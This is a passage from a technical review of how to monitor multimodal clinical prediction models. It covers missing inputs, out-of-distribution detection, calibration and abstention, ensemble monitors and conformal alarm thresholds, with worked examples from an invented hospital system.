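ShaSpec lost the least accuracy when half the inputs were missing, but FuseMoE was still more accurate with half its inputs than ShaSpec was with all of them. A hospital choosing between models should therefore compare how accurate they are with missing inputs, as well as how much their accuracy drops.

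Missing whole inputs generally reduced performance more than gaps within an input. FuseMoE's AUROC on the MIMIC-IV task fell by 0.075 when half the inputs were missing, but by only 0.017 when gaps removed half of each time series. Missing whole inputs caused the larger drop on seven of the benchmark's nine datasets.

Zheng and colleagues also compared families of models. FuseMoE, Flex-MoE and Maestro are mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each input to some of several smaller networks. This family had the largest average fall in 16 of 18 combinations of dataset and missing rate. That is a weak reason to rule out the design, because they put MIRA, which also uses experts, in another family, and one family contained only ShaSpec.

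The main benchmark does not show what happens when a model trained on complete data suddenly loses an input. Zheng and colleagues came closer in a smaller test, in which they trained models on ECGs from one dataset, adapted them to a second and removed leads only during testing. With half the leads missing, CLIMB's AUROC fell from 0.832 to 0.799 and Flex-MoE's from 0.729 to 0.658. Real faults can also be correlated in ways that random masks do not reproduce. A network failure in the invented hospital might stop both the signals and the laboratory results, leaving the model with only an old X-ray and the patient's demographics.

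### Loud and silent failures

An average error does not show whether staff could have noticed that a particular prediction was wrong. Bui and colleagues look at patients for whom the model decides correctly with all its inputs but wrongly when one is missing. They call the failure loud if the wrong prediction is close to the decision threshold, because a monitor could flag every prediction near the threshold for review, and silent if it is further away.

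For example, suppose a patient's true ejection fraction is 35%, and the complete model predicts 37%. Both are below the 40% threshold, so the decision is right. Without the echocardiogram, the prediction rises above 40% and the decision is wrong. If the monitor flags predictions within 5 points of the threshold, it would flag a prediction of 42%, which is a loud failure, but miss one of 55%, which is a silent failure.

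Bui and colleagues have measured silent failures only in synthetic data. They made the simulated echocardiogram highly informative for most patients and left about 18% of patients for whom only the ECG was useful. Across 12 runs, removing the echocardiogram raised the mean absolute error by an average of 5.5 points, and removing the ECG raised it by 1.8. The share of failures that were silent was almost the same, at 0.31 and 0.32, so the loss of the more valuable input was no harder to notice. Bui and colleagues acknowledge that this validation is circular, because it checks whether their software recovers a pattern they created. The two rates do not estimate how often a real heart model fails silently, and they would change with the width of the margin.

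These rates also depend only on the model's output. In the invented system, the input gate already detects a missing X-ray and displays a notice, so staff know about the failure. The method would be more useful for X-rays that pass the gate but belong to another patient. Suppose that in the earlier swap test, 250 of the 400 patients whose scores fell to 15% or less ended up below 12%. A monitor that flagged scores within 3 points of the ward's limit would miss those 250 patients, or 62.5% of the failures.

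### Finding out whether one modality dominates

Zheng and colleagues note that training tends to favour some modalities, so many models rely on one and make little use of the rest. A model does not necessarily rely most on the modality with the longest embedding. In the invented system, for example, the X-ray supplies 512 of the 670 numbers, but the final network could give most of them almost no weight.

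For a model with three modalities, developers should test each modality alone and each pair. Bui and colleagues did this with a synthetic echocardiogram, ECG and set of laboratory results.

| Inputs available | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|
| Echocardiogram alone | 9.7 |
| ECG alone | 12.9 |
| Laboratory results alone | 13.4 |
| ECG and laboratory results | 11.3 |
| Echocardiogram and either other input | About 8.3 |

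Removing the echocardiogram from the complete set of inputs raised the error by 3.8, compared with 0.9 for the ECG and 0.7 for the laboratory results. The ECG and laboratory results can each partly replace the other, so removing only one underestimates its contribution. Removing both raised the error by 2.2, from about 7.5 to 9.7, which is more than the sum of their separate effects.

The hospital can run the same test on each patient during use. The system would calculate the usual score and three more, each with one modality left out. This makes 38,400 predictions a day, a small load for a model of this size. Suppose the woman with pneumonia scores 19% without an X-ray. Her own X-ray raises the score to 22%, while the man's lowers it to 9%. The monitor could flag any score that one modality has moved across the ward's 15% limit, and a nurse or doctor could then check that modality.

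One modality should sometimes have a strong influence on the model's output. For example, an X-ray that shows a collapsed lung should outweigh reassuring blood results from that morning. The dominant modality may differ between groups of patients, so the team should repeat the masking test by ward, age and main diagnosis. The results will also help the hospital decide whether to switch to a reduced model when an input fails.

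### When the modalities give different predictions

Another approach is to get a separate prediction from each modality. The invented system's fusion network produces only a combined score, but developers can add a small output layer, called a head, to each modality's embedding and train these heads without changing the primary model.

In *MultiOOD*, Dong, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that such predictions tend to diverge on unfamiliar inputs. Their models identify human actions from video and from optical flow, which records how each part of the picture moves. They measured disagreement by adding up the absolute differences between the two predicted probabilities for each action. If the video head gives 80% to kicking and 10% to climbing, the optical-flow head gives the reverse, and the two agree on all other actions, the distance is 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4, out of a maximum of 2. On one dataset,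 the average distance was 0.63 for familiar actions and 1.42 for unfamiliar ones. Dong and colleagues attribute this gap to training, which never taught the heads what an unfamiliar action means, so each one guesses from the features of its own modality.

They then developed a training method, Agree-to-Disagree (A2D), to widen this gap. For each training clip, A2D rewards both heads and the combined prediction for giving the correct action a high probability. It then removes the correct action from each head's prediction and rewards the heads for disagreeing about the remaining actions. In the formula below, p is the combined prediction, p₁ and p₂ are the heads' predictions, q₁ and q₂ are those predictions without the correct action, and CE is cross-entropy, which is large when a prediction gives the correct action a low probability.

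Loss = ⅓ [CE(p) + CE(p₁) + CE(p₂)] − γ D(q₁, q₂)

Training minimizes the loss. D is the Hellinger distance, √(½ Σ(√q₁ − √q₂)²), where the sum runs over the remaining actions, and γ sets the weight given to disagreement.

The benefit varied between datasets. With false alarms held to 5%, a detector based on maximum softmax probability missed 22% of unfamiliar actions on one dataset before A2D and 7% afterwards. On the largest dataset, the miss rate only fell from 64% to 63%. The same experiments give another reason for caution about scores on joined embeddings. Before A2D, Mahalanobis distance on the joined embedding did worse than chance on two of the four near-OOD tests, with AUROCs of 0.43 and 0.36, although it did well on the other two.

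A2D could not work in this form on the invented system, which predicts only whether a patient will deteriorate. The probabilities of the two outcomes add up to 1, so heads that agree on the probability of the correct outcome must also agree on the probability of the other. A2D needs at least three possible answers, as in a model that chooses between several diagnoses.

Li, Gong and colleagues (2024) object in *DPU* that forcing disagreement equally on every training case can confuse a model about typical cases and make it less accurate. Their method keeps a running average embedding for each class and encourages less disagreement for cases close to that average. In Dong and colleagues' experiments, though, A2D usually had little effect on accuracy for familiar actions. Accuracy rose from 89.3% to 90.6% on one dataset and fell from 80.1% to 79.5% on the largest.

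### Disagreement alone is a weak detector

In *Modality-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection for Multi-Modal Action Recognition*, Doorenbos, Vu and colleagues (2026) found that disagreement between heads was a poor OOD score, even after A2D training. They proposed replacing it with a score that compares the heads with the combined prediction.

Their method uses familiar cases to learn how the model normally combines its modalities. For each class, it fits a formula that estimates the combined logit as a weighted sum of the heads' logits plus a constant. On one dataset, these estimates had a correlation of 0.998 with the model's real logits. For a new case, the method converts the estimated and real logits into probabilities and measures the distance between them. A large distance means the model has combined its inputs in an unusual way.

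With false alarms held to 5%, the replacement missed fewer unfamiliar actions than disagreement did, by 9.9 percentage points in a near-OOD test and 16 points in a far-OOD test. By itself, it still missed 64% of unfamiliar actions in one near-OOD test and 57% in a far-OOD one, so Doorenbos and colleagues combined it with a score from the joined embedding and with the model's logits. The combined detector missed 64.0% and 41.6% in these two tests. Without the replacement, it would have missed 64.8% and 41.7%, so most of the improvement came from the embedding score and the logits.

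A worked example suggests a further problem for a clinical monitor. Suppose the invented system estimates its combined logit by weighting the signals by 0.5, the X-ray by 0.3 and the tabular data by 0.2, then adding a constant of −0.17. The table shows the woman's predicted risk with each X-ray.

| Prediction | Her own X-ray | The man's X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| Signals head | 30% | 30% |
| X-ray head | 25% | 3% |
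| Table head | 15% | 15% |
| Estimate from the three heads | 22% | 12% |
| Primary model's score | 22% | 9% |

With the man's X-ray, the signals head and the X-ray head disagree by 27 percentage points, but the primary model's score is only 3 points from the estimate. The new score might miss the mix-up because the model has combined the wrong information in its usual way. Disagreement between the heads may still help detect X-rays from the wrong patient, even if it is a weak sign of unfamiliar data in general.

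A fixed limit on the difference between the heads' predicted risks would mainly flag the sickest patients. Predictions of 2% and 4% differ by 2 points, while predictions of 20% and 40% differ by 20 points, although one risk is double the other in both cases. Comparing logits would reduce this effect. To set the limit, the team should also measure how much the heads normally disagree, since an X-ray and a blood test carry different information even when both are correct.

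Nearly all the tests in these three studies used action-recognition video, and none involved patients. Doorenbos and colleagues also tested their method on colour and depth images of objects, where its AUROC was 0.982, compared with 0.974 for the best alternative. Video and optical flow come from the same recording and show the same moment, whereas a ward's signals, X-rays and laboratory results can be hours apart. A patient's modalities may therefore disagree only because the patient's condition has changed.

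### Endoscopy images with text

In *DBMF*, Yue, Treanor and colleagues (2026) tested a multimodal OOD method that detects unfamiliar endoscopy images of the digestive tract. One branch compares each image with short text descriptions of normal findings, and the other calculates the Mahalanobis distance of the image's embedding. The method puts the two scores on the same scale and takes a weighted sum.

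The text branch had an AUROC of 0.821 and the image branch 0.825 on the harder of two datasets, with the better of two image networks. Combining their scores raised the AUROC to 0.858. At a 5% false alarm rate, the combined score still missed 52% of the OOD images, compared with 64% for the text branch and 61% for the image branch. The result supports combining scores that make different errors, but it has little relevance to conflicts within a patient's data. The text is the phrase "a photo of normal" followed by a class name, so it contains no information about the patient. Yue and colleagues also treated all diseased images as OOD, which limits the result in the same way as some of Abdi and colleagues' tests.

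### Models that show how they combine evidence

Developers can give a monitor more information by designing the primary model to expose how it combines its inputs. *Multimodal Routing for Interpretable, Robust, and Auditable Clinical Prediction* (Hooman, Larson and colleagues, 2026) describes such a model for intensive care. The model uses structured records, clinical notes and chest X-rays, and sends information along ten separate routes. Three routes carry one modality each, and one combines all three. The other six cover every ordered pair of modalities, so there is one route for interpreting the notes in light of the X-ray and another for the reverse.

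For each patient, the model calculates how active each route is and how much weight that route has for each outcome. The weights add up to 1. A route's contribution to the prediction is the product of its weight, its activity and its content. If the X-ray is missing, the model switches off the six routes that use it and redistributes the weights among the remaining four, without retraining. An auditor can then see whether the prediction rests on several sources or on one.

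A route with a large weight may contribute little if its content is close to zero, so a monitor should record the whole contribution rather than the weight alone. The weights also add up to 1 however many modalities are missing, so they cannot show that the evidence as a whole has become weaker. A hospital would also have to adopt a model built with these routes, because it cannot add them to a finished model as it can add heads.

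Fusion can also measure conflict between inputs explicitly. Dempster–Shafer theory, a method of combining evidence from the 1960s and 1970s, divides each source's belief among the possible answers and "don't know". Suppose the signals assign 0.7 to deterioration, 0.1 to no deterioration and 0.2 to "don't know", while the X-ray assigns 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 respectively. The conflict is the total belief in contradictory pairs of answers, which is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.50.

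Now suppose that both inputs are poor, and that each assigns 0.2 to deterioration, 0.2 to no deterioration and 0.6 to "don't know". The conflict is only 0.08. A single probability would be 50% both here and in the earlier case, but staff should check for a mix-up or a sudden change in the earlier case and obtain better data in this one. The standard combination rule removes the conflict from the final answer by rescaling the remaining beliefs to add up to 1, so the monitor has to read the conflict before this step. The method also depends on each network assigning enough belief to "don't know" when it is uncertain. A network that is confident about an unfamiliar X-ray will produce a misleading conflict value, or no conflict at all.

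### The evidence for signals, images and tables together

None of the studies in this section tests a monitor on a model that combines bedside signals, images and a table of patient data. The MIMIC-IV task in MuteBench is the closest match, with hourly measurements, images, ECGs and text. But it measures how accuracy falls when inputs are missing, not whether a monitor can detect conflicting or mismatched inputs. Its images, ECGs and text were also supplied as embeddings, so it does not show how a blurred X-ray or noisy ECG would affect the encoders. Hooman and colleagues' model uses X-rays and structured records, but its third modality is notes rather than bedside signals.

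Suitable data are hard to collect. Bui and colleagues started with 6,324 echocardiogram studies from patients who also had an ECG on record. Only 1,678 had an ECG within 24 hours, and 1,208 of those studies took place during a hospital admission. In MedFuse, 26.2% of cases had an X-ray. At that rate, a hospital would need about 7,600 patients to obtain 2,000 with complete data. Those 2,000 would probably be sicker than the rest, because doctors order X-rays for patients they are worried about.

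The hospital can create some of the missing evidence itself. It can swap X-rays between held-out patients, hide one modality at a time and shift laboratory values by known amounts, then count how many of these faults each monitor detects. This test doesn't require patient outcomes, because the hospital knows which inputs it altered. Real conflicts between correct inputs, such as a clear X-ray in a patient with a clot in the lung, are harder to create, so the hospital will have to find them in its records.

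## Estimating whether a prediction is wrong

A prediction can be wrong even when every input is familiar and the modalities agree. To catch such errors, developers estimate how uncertain each prediction is and let the system withhold the least certain ones. This helps only if uncertain predictions are wrong more often than confident ones, which may not be the case in models that combine bedside measurements with chest X-rays.

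### Entropy and the two sources of uncertainty

The usual measure of uncertainty is Shannon entropy, which a monitor computes from the predicted probabilities:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

The sum runs over the possible outcomes. With two outcomes, entropy is 1 bit when each has a probability of 50%, and 0 when one of them is certain. It is 0.76 bits for the woman with pneumonia (22%) and 0.24 bits for the bleeding man (4%), even though his prediction was the wrong one. In a model with one output, entropy, like maximum softmax probability, only ranks patients by how close their predicted risk is to 50%.

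Entropy also mixes two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the data. For example, two patients with identical records can have different outcomes, and more training data would not change that. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned, such as when only three training patients had a particular lung disease, and more data would reduce it.

Developers can separate the two by training several models and comparing their answers. If five models give the woman risks of 2%, 5%, 10%, 33% and 60%, the average is 22% and its entropy is 0.76 bits, as before. The entropies of the five separate predictions average only 0.56 bits. The remaining 0.20 bits come from disagreement between the models, which measures epistemic uncertainty. If all five models gave 22%, this remainder would be zero, but 22% could still be wrong, because models that lack the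 same information can agree on a wrong answer.

### Calibration error and abstention

For abstention to work well, a model's confidence should match how often it is right. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the mismatch. Developers sort predictions into bins by confidence, which here means the probability of whichever answer the model rates as more likely. They then compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy:

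ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of predictions in bin b, and n is the total. If one bin holds 800 predictions with an average confidence of 95% and an accuracy of 92%, and another holds the remaining 200 with an average confidence of 70% and an accuracy of 60%, the ECE is 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 10 = 4.4 percentage points.

With abstention, the system gives a prediction only if its uncertainty is at or below a threshold. A stricter threshold reduces coverage, the share of cases that receive a prediction, and is meant to reduce the error rate among them. For example, if 100 of 1,000 predictions are wrong and the system withholds the 200 most uncertain, including 60 of the wrong ones, coverage falls to 80% and the error rate among the rest falls from 10% to 5%. Clinicians then have to handle 200 cases without the model's help, including 140 that it had right.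 If only 10 of the 200 are wrong, the error rate rises to about 11%, and withholding cases at random would have been better. Conformal methods, which COMPOSER uses, are one way to set the threshold.

### Abstention across 25 conditions

*An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner, 2026) tested abstention on intensive-care patients who had both time-series data in MIMIC-IV and a frontal chest X-ray. The models were trained on 7,841 examples to estimate the probability of each of 25 conditions, including pneumonia, shock and high blood pressure. Three models combined the modalities: DrFuse, MeTra and a version of MedFuse that joins its embeddings end to end, as the invented system does. Two others each used a single modality, either the time series or the X-ray.

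For each condition, the researchers withheld a growing share of the predictions, starting with those with the highest entropy, and recalculated AUROC on the rest. Selective AUROC summarises the results across all coverage levels. If abstention removes the right cases, selective AUROC should be higher than ordinary AUROC. The table gives averages over the 25 conditions.

| Model | AUROC | Selective AUROC | ECE, all patients | ECE, patients with the condition |
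|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signals only | 0.681 | 0.625 | 1.42% | 60.35% |
| X-ray only | 0.654 | 0.643 | 9.41% | 54.67% |
| MedFuse | 0.739 | 0.705 | 2.08% | 49.20% |
| DrFuse | 0.726 | 0.677 | 2.54% | 51.98% |
| MeTra | 0.707 | 0.661 | 2.32% | 55.52% |

Each model ranked patients less well once abstention had removed the uncertain cases. MedFuse fell from an AUROC of 0.739 to a selective AUROC of 0.705, which was still higher than that of either single-modality model. Its drop of 0.034 was smaller than the signals model's (0.056) but larger than the X-ray model's (0.011). These averages support the claim that fusion improved the ranking of patients without making abstention useful. They do not support the broader claim, which Lechuga López and colleagues make in their introduction, that fusion substantially degrades selective prediction. The reported spread of MedFuse's selective AUROC (±0.136)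 is also four times its drop.

### How an error of 2% can hide one of 49%

The gap between the two ECE columns is easiest to see in a rare condition such as gastrointestinal bleeding, which affected 7.08% of training patients. The signals model's ECE for bleeding was 0.58% overall, 6.89% among patients without it and 91.64% among patients with it.

These figures fit a model that predicts "no bleeding" for practically everyone, with about 93% confidence. Of 1,000 patients, 929 have no bleeding and 71 do, so the model is right 93% of the time and its confidence looks accurate. But its confidence is about 7 points too low for the 929 patients it always gets right, and about 92 points too high for the 71 it always gets wrong. Weighted by the number of patients, these errors are 6.4 and 6.5 points in opposite directions, so they cancel out in the overall figure.

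Lechuga López and colleagues interpret the high figures as severe miscalibration, but part of the gap is unavoidable. A model that gave every patient a 7% risk of bleeding would be perfectly calibrated by the usual definition, yet its ECE among patients who were bleeding would be 93%. The figure for patients with the condition therefore reflects both how poorly the model recognises them and how accurate its probabilities are. This figure is still worth reporting, because an overall ECE of 2% could lead a hospital to trust a model that gives a confident but wrong "no" for nearly every patient with the condition.

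The choice of bins does not explain the gap. With between 5 and 50 bins, MedFuse's overall ECE ranged from 1.85% to 3.26%, while its ECE among patients with the condition stayed between 49% and 50%.

### Why abstention withholds the wrong cases

When a condition is rare, few patients have a predicted risk far above 50%. The patients with the highest predicted risk then have the highest entropy, so abstention removes them first.

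A well-calibrated model might give 900 patients a risk of 2% and another 100 a risk of 40%. Eighteen of the 900 and 40 of the 100 would have the condition, and the AUROC would be 0.81. If the model abstains on the 100 uncertain predictions, all the remaining patients have the same score and the AUROC falls to 0.50. The 18 remaining patients with the condition are silent failures, because the model confidently predicts that they do not have it.

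The error rate falls in the same example. If every risk below 50% counts as a "no", the model is wrong about 58 of 1,000 patients (5.8%) before abstention and 18 of 900 (2%) afterwards. A lower selective AUROC therefore does not mean that more of the remaining answers are wrong. The 100 patients whose predictions are withheld include 40 of the 58 with the condition, so abstention helps if a doctor sees all 100 promptly. If nobody reviews the patients without a score, abstention hides the model's most useful warnings.

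The results for individual conditions fit this explanation. MedFuse's selective AUROC was higher than its ordinary AUROC for all nine conditions that affected more than 23% of training patients, but for only one of the 16 less common ones.

| Condition | Share of training patients | AUROC | Selective AUROC | ECE, patients with the condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acute cerebrovascular disease | 8.0% | 0.856 | 0.560 | 50.56% |
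| Pneumonia | 18.8% | 0.750 | 0.669 | 61.13% |
| Shock | 18.0% | 0.820 | 0.748 | 38.14% |
| Respiratory failure | 28.4% | 0.817 | 0.872 | 25.38% |

The exception was conduction disorders, which affect the heart's electrical system. The X-ray model recognised them much better than the signals model (AUROC 0.814 against 0.627), perhaps because many of these patients have a pacemaker visible on the X-ray. A model that makes some positive predictions with high confidence still keeps some of the patients with the condition when it abstains on uncertain cases.

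In all three fusion models, conditions with a higher ECE among affected patients tended to have a lower selective AUROC. Lechuga López and colleagues reasonably treat this as a warning sign that abstention will fail, but this doesn't show that poor calibration causes the failure, since the rarity of a condition could produce both. Temperature scaling, a standard calibration method, didn't help. It divides every logit by the same number, which brings confidence closer to accuracy but leaves patients in the same order of uncertainty. The system therefore withholds the same cases, and MedFuse's selective AUROC stayed at 0.705.

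Entropy would be a poor basis for abstention in the invented system. It would withhold scores near 50%, but the ward reviews everyone above 15%, so those patients clearly need a doctor. The decision is least certain near 15%, so a monitor should measure how far a score is from that threshold, on the logit scale if possible. This monitor would still not flag the bleeding man's score of 4%.

### Giving rare cases more weight

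As a possible remedy, Lechuga López and colleagues retrained the three fusion models so that errors on patients with a rare condition counted for more. The table shows the averages before and after retraining. AUPRC, the area under the precision–recall curve, resembles AUROC but depends on the share of top-ranked patients who have the condition.

| Model | ECE, patients with the condition | ECE, all patients | Selective AUROC | Selective AUPRC |
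|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedFuse | 49.20% → 8.36% | 2.08% → 4.88% | 0.705 → 0.764 | 0.396 → 0.532 |
| DrFuse | 51.98% → 7.64% | 2.54% → 5.28% | 0.677 → 0.721 | 0.352 → 0.494 |
| MeTra | 55.52% → 11.32% | 2.32% → 5.22% | 0.661 → 0.699 | 0.333 → 0.456 |

These gains look substantial, but the researchers write that selective prediction remained largely unchanged, with small average increases that were rarely statistically significant. "Largely unchanged" understates a rise in selective AUPRC of more than a third in all three models, though their caution has some basis. Each result comes from five training runs, so a significance test has little power, and the effect varied by condition. MedFuse's selective AUROC rose for 17 conditions (from 0.560 to 0.872 for acute cerebrovascular disease) but fell for all eight conditions that affected more than a quarter of patients. For DrFuse and MeTra, selective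 AUROC rose only to the level of the retrained models' ordinary AUROC (0.720 and 0.699), so abstention no longer worsened the average ranking but did not improve it.

Some of the gain may come from shifting the risk at which the model is most uncertain, rather than from better knowledge of the patients. If training counts each patient with a condition ten times, a true risk of 9% produces an output of about 50%. The model then abstains on patients whose true risk is near 9% and keeps its predictions for those at much lower or higher risk. A hospital could get much the same effect from the original model by measuring uncertainty around 9% instead of 50%. It would also keep usable probabilities, whereas it would have to correct the reweighted output before showing it on a ward screen as a percentage risk.

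### Training on deliberately doubtful cases

*Data-Driven Priors for Uncertainty-Aware Deterioration Risk Prediction with Multimodal Data* (Lechuga López, Rudner and Shamout, 2026), by the same three researchers, reports larger gains from a method called MedCertAIn. The method starts from a Bayesian neural network, which replaces each fixed weight with a range of plausible values. Before training, a prior describes which values are plausible. Standard priors contain no information about patients, so the researchers built one from examples on which a model ought to be uncertain.

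They obtained these examples without a doctor's labels. In the training data, they damaged signals by adding noise, deleting the start of a recording or reversing it in time, and they damaged X-rays by blurring, cropping, flipping or inverting them. They also selected 862 patients whose signals and X-ray had unusually dissimilar embeddings. The network is trained to predict outcomes correctly for ordinary patients and to keep its output near 50% on the doubtful examples. To score a patient, it samples several sets of weights and averages the predictions.

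The task was to predict death in hospital from the first 48 hours of intensive care, with 4,485 patients for training and 1,242 for testing.

| Model | AUROC | Selective AUROC | Selective AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedFuse | 0.819 | 0.659 | 0.203 |
| DrFuse | 0.817 | 0.785 | 0.437 |
| Bayesian MedFuse with a standard prior | 0.820 | 0.711 | 0.357 |
| MedCertAIn | 0.835 | 0.857 | 0.599 |

MedCertAIn was the only one of the four whose AUROC improved with abstention. Most of the gain came from the damaged data, which alone raised selective AUROC to 0.841, compared with 0.749 for the dissimilar patients alone. Selective AUROC also rose in every age group, though less in patients aged 18 to 45 (to 0.723) than in those over 60 (to 0.863).

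Lechuga López and colleagues describe calibration as similar across the models, so better abstention did not require better calibration here. The selective scores average over every rejection rate up to 99%, where only about 12 of the 1,242 test patients remain. A hospital would want to know how the models perform when only the first 5% or 10% of cases are withheld.

The method is promising for deterioration models, but it was tested on only one outcome in one hospital's data, and every patient had both modalities. In the study of 25 conditions, a related kind of prior raised MedFuse's selective AUROC only from 0.705 to 0.729, less than reweighting did. Reversed recordings and inverted X-rays are crude simulations of the faults that occur on a ward, and the researchers recommend trying more realistic ones.

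### Five models check a closed detector

A hospital that buys a finished model cannot retrain it. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (Fang, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor developed at Stanford for this situation. The Ensembled Monitoring Model consists of five separate networks that perform the same task as the primary model. It needs only the primary model's input and final answer.

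The primary model was a commercial product, cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration, that detects bleeding inside the skull. The team trained the five networks on up to 18,370 head CT scans from a public competition and tested them on 2,919 scans from Stanford, 45% of which showed bleeding. Each network classified a scan as showing bleeding or not, and the monitor counted how many of the five results matched the detector's.

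| | Detector right | Detector wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All five networks agreed with it | 1,479 | 138 |
| At least one disagreed | 848 | 454 |

The detector was right on 91% of the scans with full agreement and 65% of the others, so the count helps predict errors. Full agreement was most common when the bleeding was large or the brain was clearly normal.

The main weakness is the 138 shared errors, most of which involved very small bleeds, or calcium deposits and tumours that look like blood. The published counts imply that the detector missed bleeding in 532 of the 1,315 scans that had it, and that all five networks also missed it in 117 of those 532. Fang and colleagues warn that full agreement on a wrong answer could give doctors false confidence.

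An alarm for every disagreement would have flagged 45% of the scans, so the team set stricter thresholds. When the detector reported bleeding, the monitor advised less confidence if at most two of the five networks agreed with the detector. When the detector reported no bleeding, the monitor advised less confidence only if all five networks disagreed.

The value of these alarms depends on how common bleeding is. At Stanford, 35% of inpatient scans had bleeding, compared with only 7% of emergency department scans. The team resampled the test scans to simulate three frequencies of bleeding. The table shows the relative improvement in accuracy if a radiologist corrects every flagged error, and the rate of unnecessary reviews.

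| Frequency of bleeding | Detector reports bleeding: improvement | Unnecessary reviews | Detector reports none: improvement | Unnecessary reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4.7% | 0.89% | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| 15% | 11% | 0.45% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| 5% | 38% | 0.14% | 0.41% | 1.4% |

When bleeding is rare, many of the detector's positive findings are false, so the monitor has many errors to correct. At the detector's measured error rates, about 87% of its positive findings would be right if 30% of cases had bleeding, but only 46% would be right if 5% did. At the lower frequency, its negative findings would be right 98% of the time, so checking them would help little.

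Fang and colleagues conclude that alarms on negative findings are worthwhile only at the 30% frequency. A hospital might reasonably accept them at lower frequencies, because an improvement in accuracy and a rate of unnecessary reviews are different quantities, and a missed bleed can kill a patient while a second look takes minutes. The figures also assume that radiologists make no mistakes on review, so the real improvement would be smaller.

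### Why models agree on a wrong answer

If five networks each misread a fifth of scans, independently of the detector and of each other, all five would share about one in 3,000 of the detector's errors. The detector made 592 errors, so the expected number shared by all five would be close to zero. The actual number was 138, or 23%.

The five networks differed in design but were trained on the same scans and labels, and all began with weights trained on everyday photographs. The detector's maker does not disclose its training data, which may have included some of the same scans. Even with separate data, a barely visible bleed is hard for every network to detect. Different designs help when one network has learned something that another has missed, but not when the scan contains too little information or the training set has too few subtle bleeds.

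An ensemble on the ward would have the same problem with the bleeding man. Five new models trained on the invented system's inputs would also lack any record of his beta-blocker, so they would probably all predict a risk of around 4%.

### What an ensemble would need for signals, X-rays and tables

Fang and colleagues tested their monitor on one kind of image. To extend it to the invented system, the hospital would have to give the five models different combinations of inputs. If all five used the X-ray, they would tend to make the same mistake when it belonged to another patient, but a model that didn't use the X-ray might disagree.

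The monitor would also need a new definition of agreement, because the system gives a risk rather than a yes or no. Counting how many models put the risk on the same side of the ward's 15% limit is simple, but risks of 14% and 16% would then count as a disagreement. Comparing the models' logits would avoid this. Patients without an X-ray need their own thresholds, because agreement between models that all rely on the signals and the table is weaker evidence that the prediction is right.

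Training data may be the largest obstacle. In the Stanford study, the benefit of more scans began to level off at about 10,000. If the same number applied here and X-rays were as scarce as in MedFuse's mortality test set, the hospital would need records from about 38,000 patients. Doctors wouldn't have to label the records, because the hospital could use the recorded outcomes. But if a high score leads a doctor to treat a patient in time, the patient may never deteriorate, and the monitor would then learn to treat a correct warning as an error.

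The hospital would also have to check the result in different patient groups. Fang, Cheuy and colleagues (2026) report in *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* that the head CT monitor's performance differed by sex, age and race, probably because some groups were under-represented in the training data or differed from the patients in the test set. Full agreement may deserve less trust in groups that are less well represented in the monitor's training data.

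## Setting alarm thresholds and combining monitors

The monitors described so far use different scales. An X-ray embedding might have a squared Mahalanobis distance of 600, while five models might disagree about a patient's risk by 0.20 bits. To choose a threshold, the hospital needs to know how often an ordinary patient would score as high, which neither number shows. A conformal p-value estimates this by comparing each new score with the scores of a reference set of held-out familiar cases.

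### From a score to a p-value

For a reference set of n cases, the formula is:

p = (1 + number of reference scores at least as high as the new score) / (n + 1)

Suppose the hospital has 999 reference X-rays, and four of them score at least as high as a new one. Then the new X-ray's p-value is (1 + 4)/1,000 = 0.005, or 0.5%. The monitor raises an alarm if its threshold is 1%, but not if it is 0.2%.

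The formula ranks the new X-ray's score among those of the 999 others. If the 1,000 X-rays are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely, the new score is equally likely to take any rank from first to thousandth. Its p-value is 0.01 or less only if it ranks among the ten highest, which has a probability of 10 in 1,000. An alarm at p ≤ 0.01 therefore has a false-alarm rate of at most 1%, whatever the distribution of the scores.

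This guarantee covers only false alarms, so even a detector that gave every X-ray a random score would satisfy it. Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues (2022) point out in *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that nobody can guarantee a detector's sensitivity without knowing in advance what the unfamiliar inputs will look like. A p-value of 0.005 also doesn't mean that the X-ray has a 0.5% chance of being familiar, because that chance also depends on how common unfamiliar X-rays are.

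Developers can easily violate exchangeability. If they take the reference cases from the data they used to fit the score, those cases will look more ordinary than new patients, and the monitor will raise too many alarms. The same can happen if they collect the reference cases in summer and the ward then fills with pneumonia patients in winter. Researchers have extended conformal methods to covariate shift and label shift, according to *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (2026), but for a ward, collecting reference cases across a whole year is usually simpler.

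Developers should also check whether high or low scores are suspicious before they copy a formula. *ConfHit* (2026) treats low scores as suspicious, so it counts the reference scores that are no higher than the new one. High scores are suspicious here, so the same formula would flag the most ordinary patients.

### An unlucky reference set

The 1% rate is an average over all the reference sets the hospital might have drawn, and the rate for the one set it has may be higher or lower. In *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) show how much it can vary. If the scores are continuous and the n reference cases are independent, the true false-alarm rate for a single set follows a Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution, where k is the threshold multiplied by n + 1 and rounded down.

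With 999 reference cases and a 1% threshold, k is 10, and the true rate has a 95% chance of lying between about 0.5% and 1.7%. Stricter thresholds need more cases. With 499 cases and a 0.2% threshold, k is 1, so the alarm depends only on the highest reference score. The true rate then has about a 14% chance of being more than double the intended rate, compared with about 0.5% for 4,999 cases at the same threshold.

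A hospital that wants more certainty about its false-alarm rate can adjust the p-values upwards. With 1,000 reference cases, one of Bates and colleagues' adjustments raises a p-value of 0.025 to 0.038, and the smallest possible p-value from about 0.001 to 0.0046. For at least 90% of reference sets, the false-alarm rate is then no higher than intended at any threshold. The adjustment also lowers sensitivity, and with only 1,000 cases a monitor with a threshold of 0.002 can never raise an alarm.

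### The daily number of false alarms

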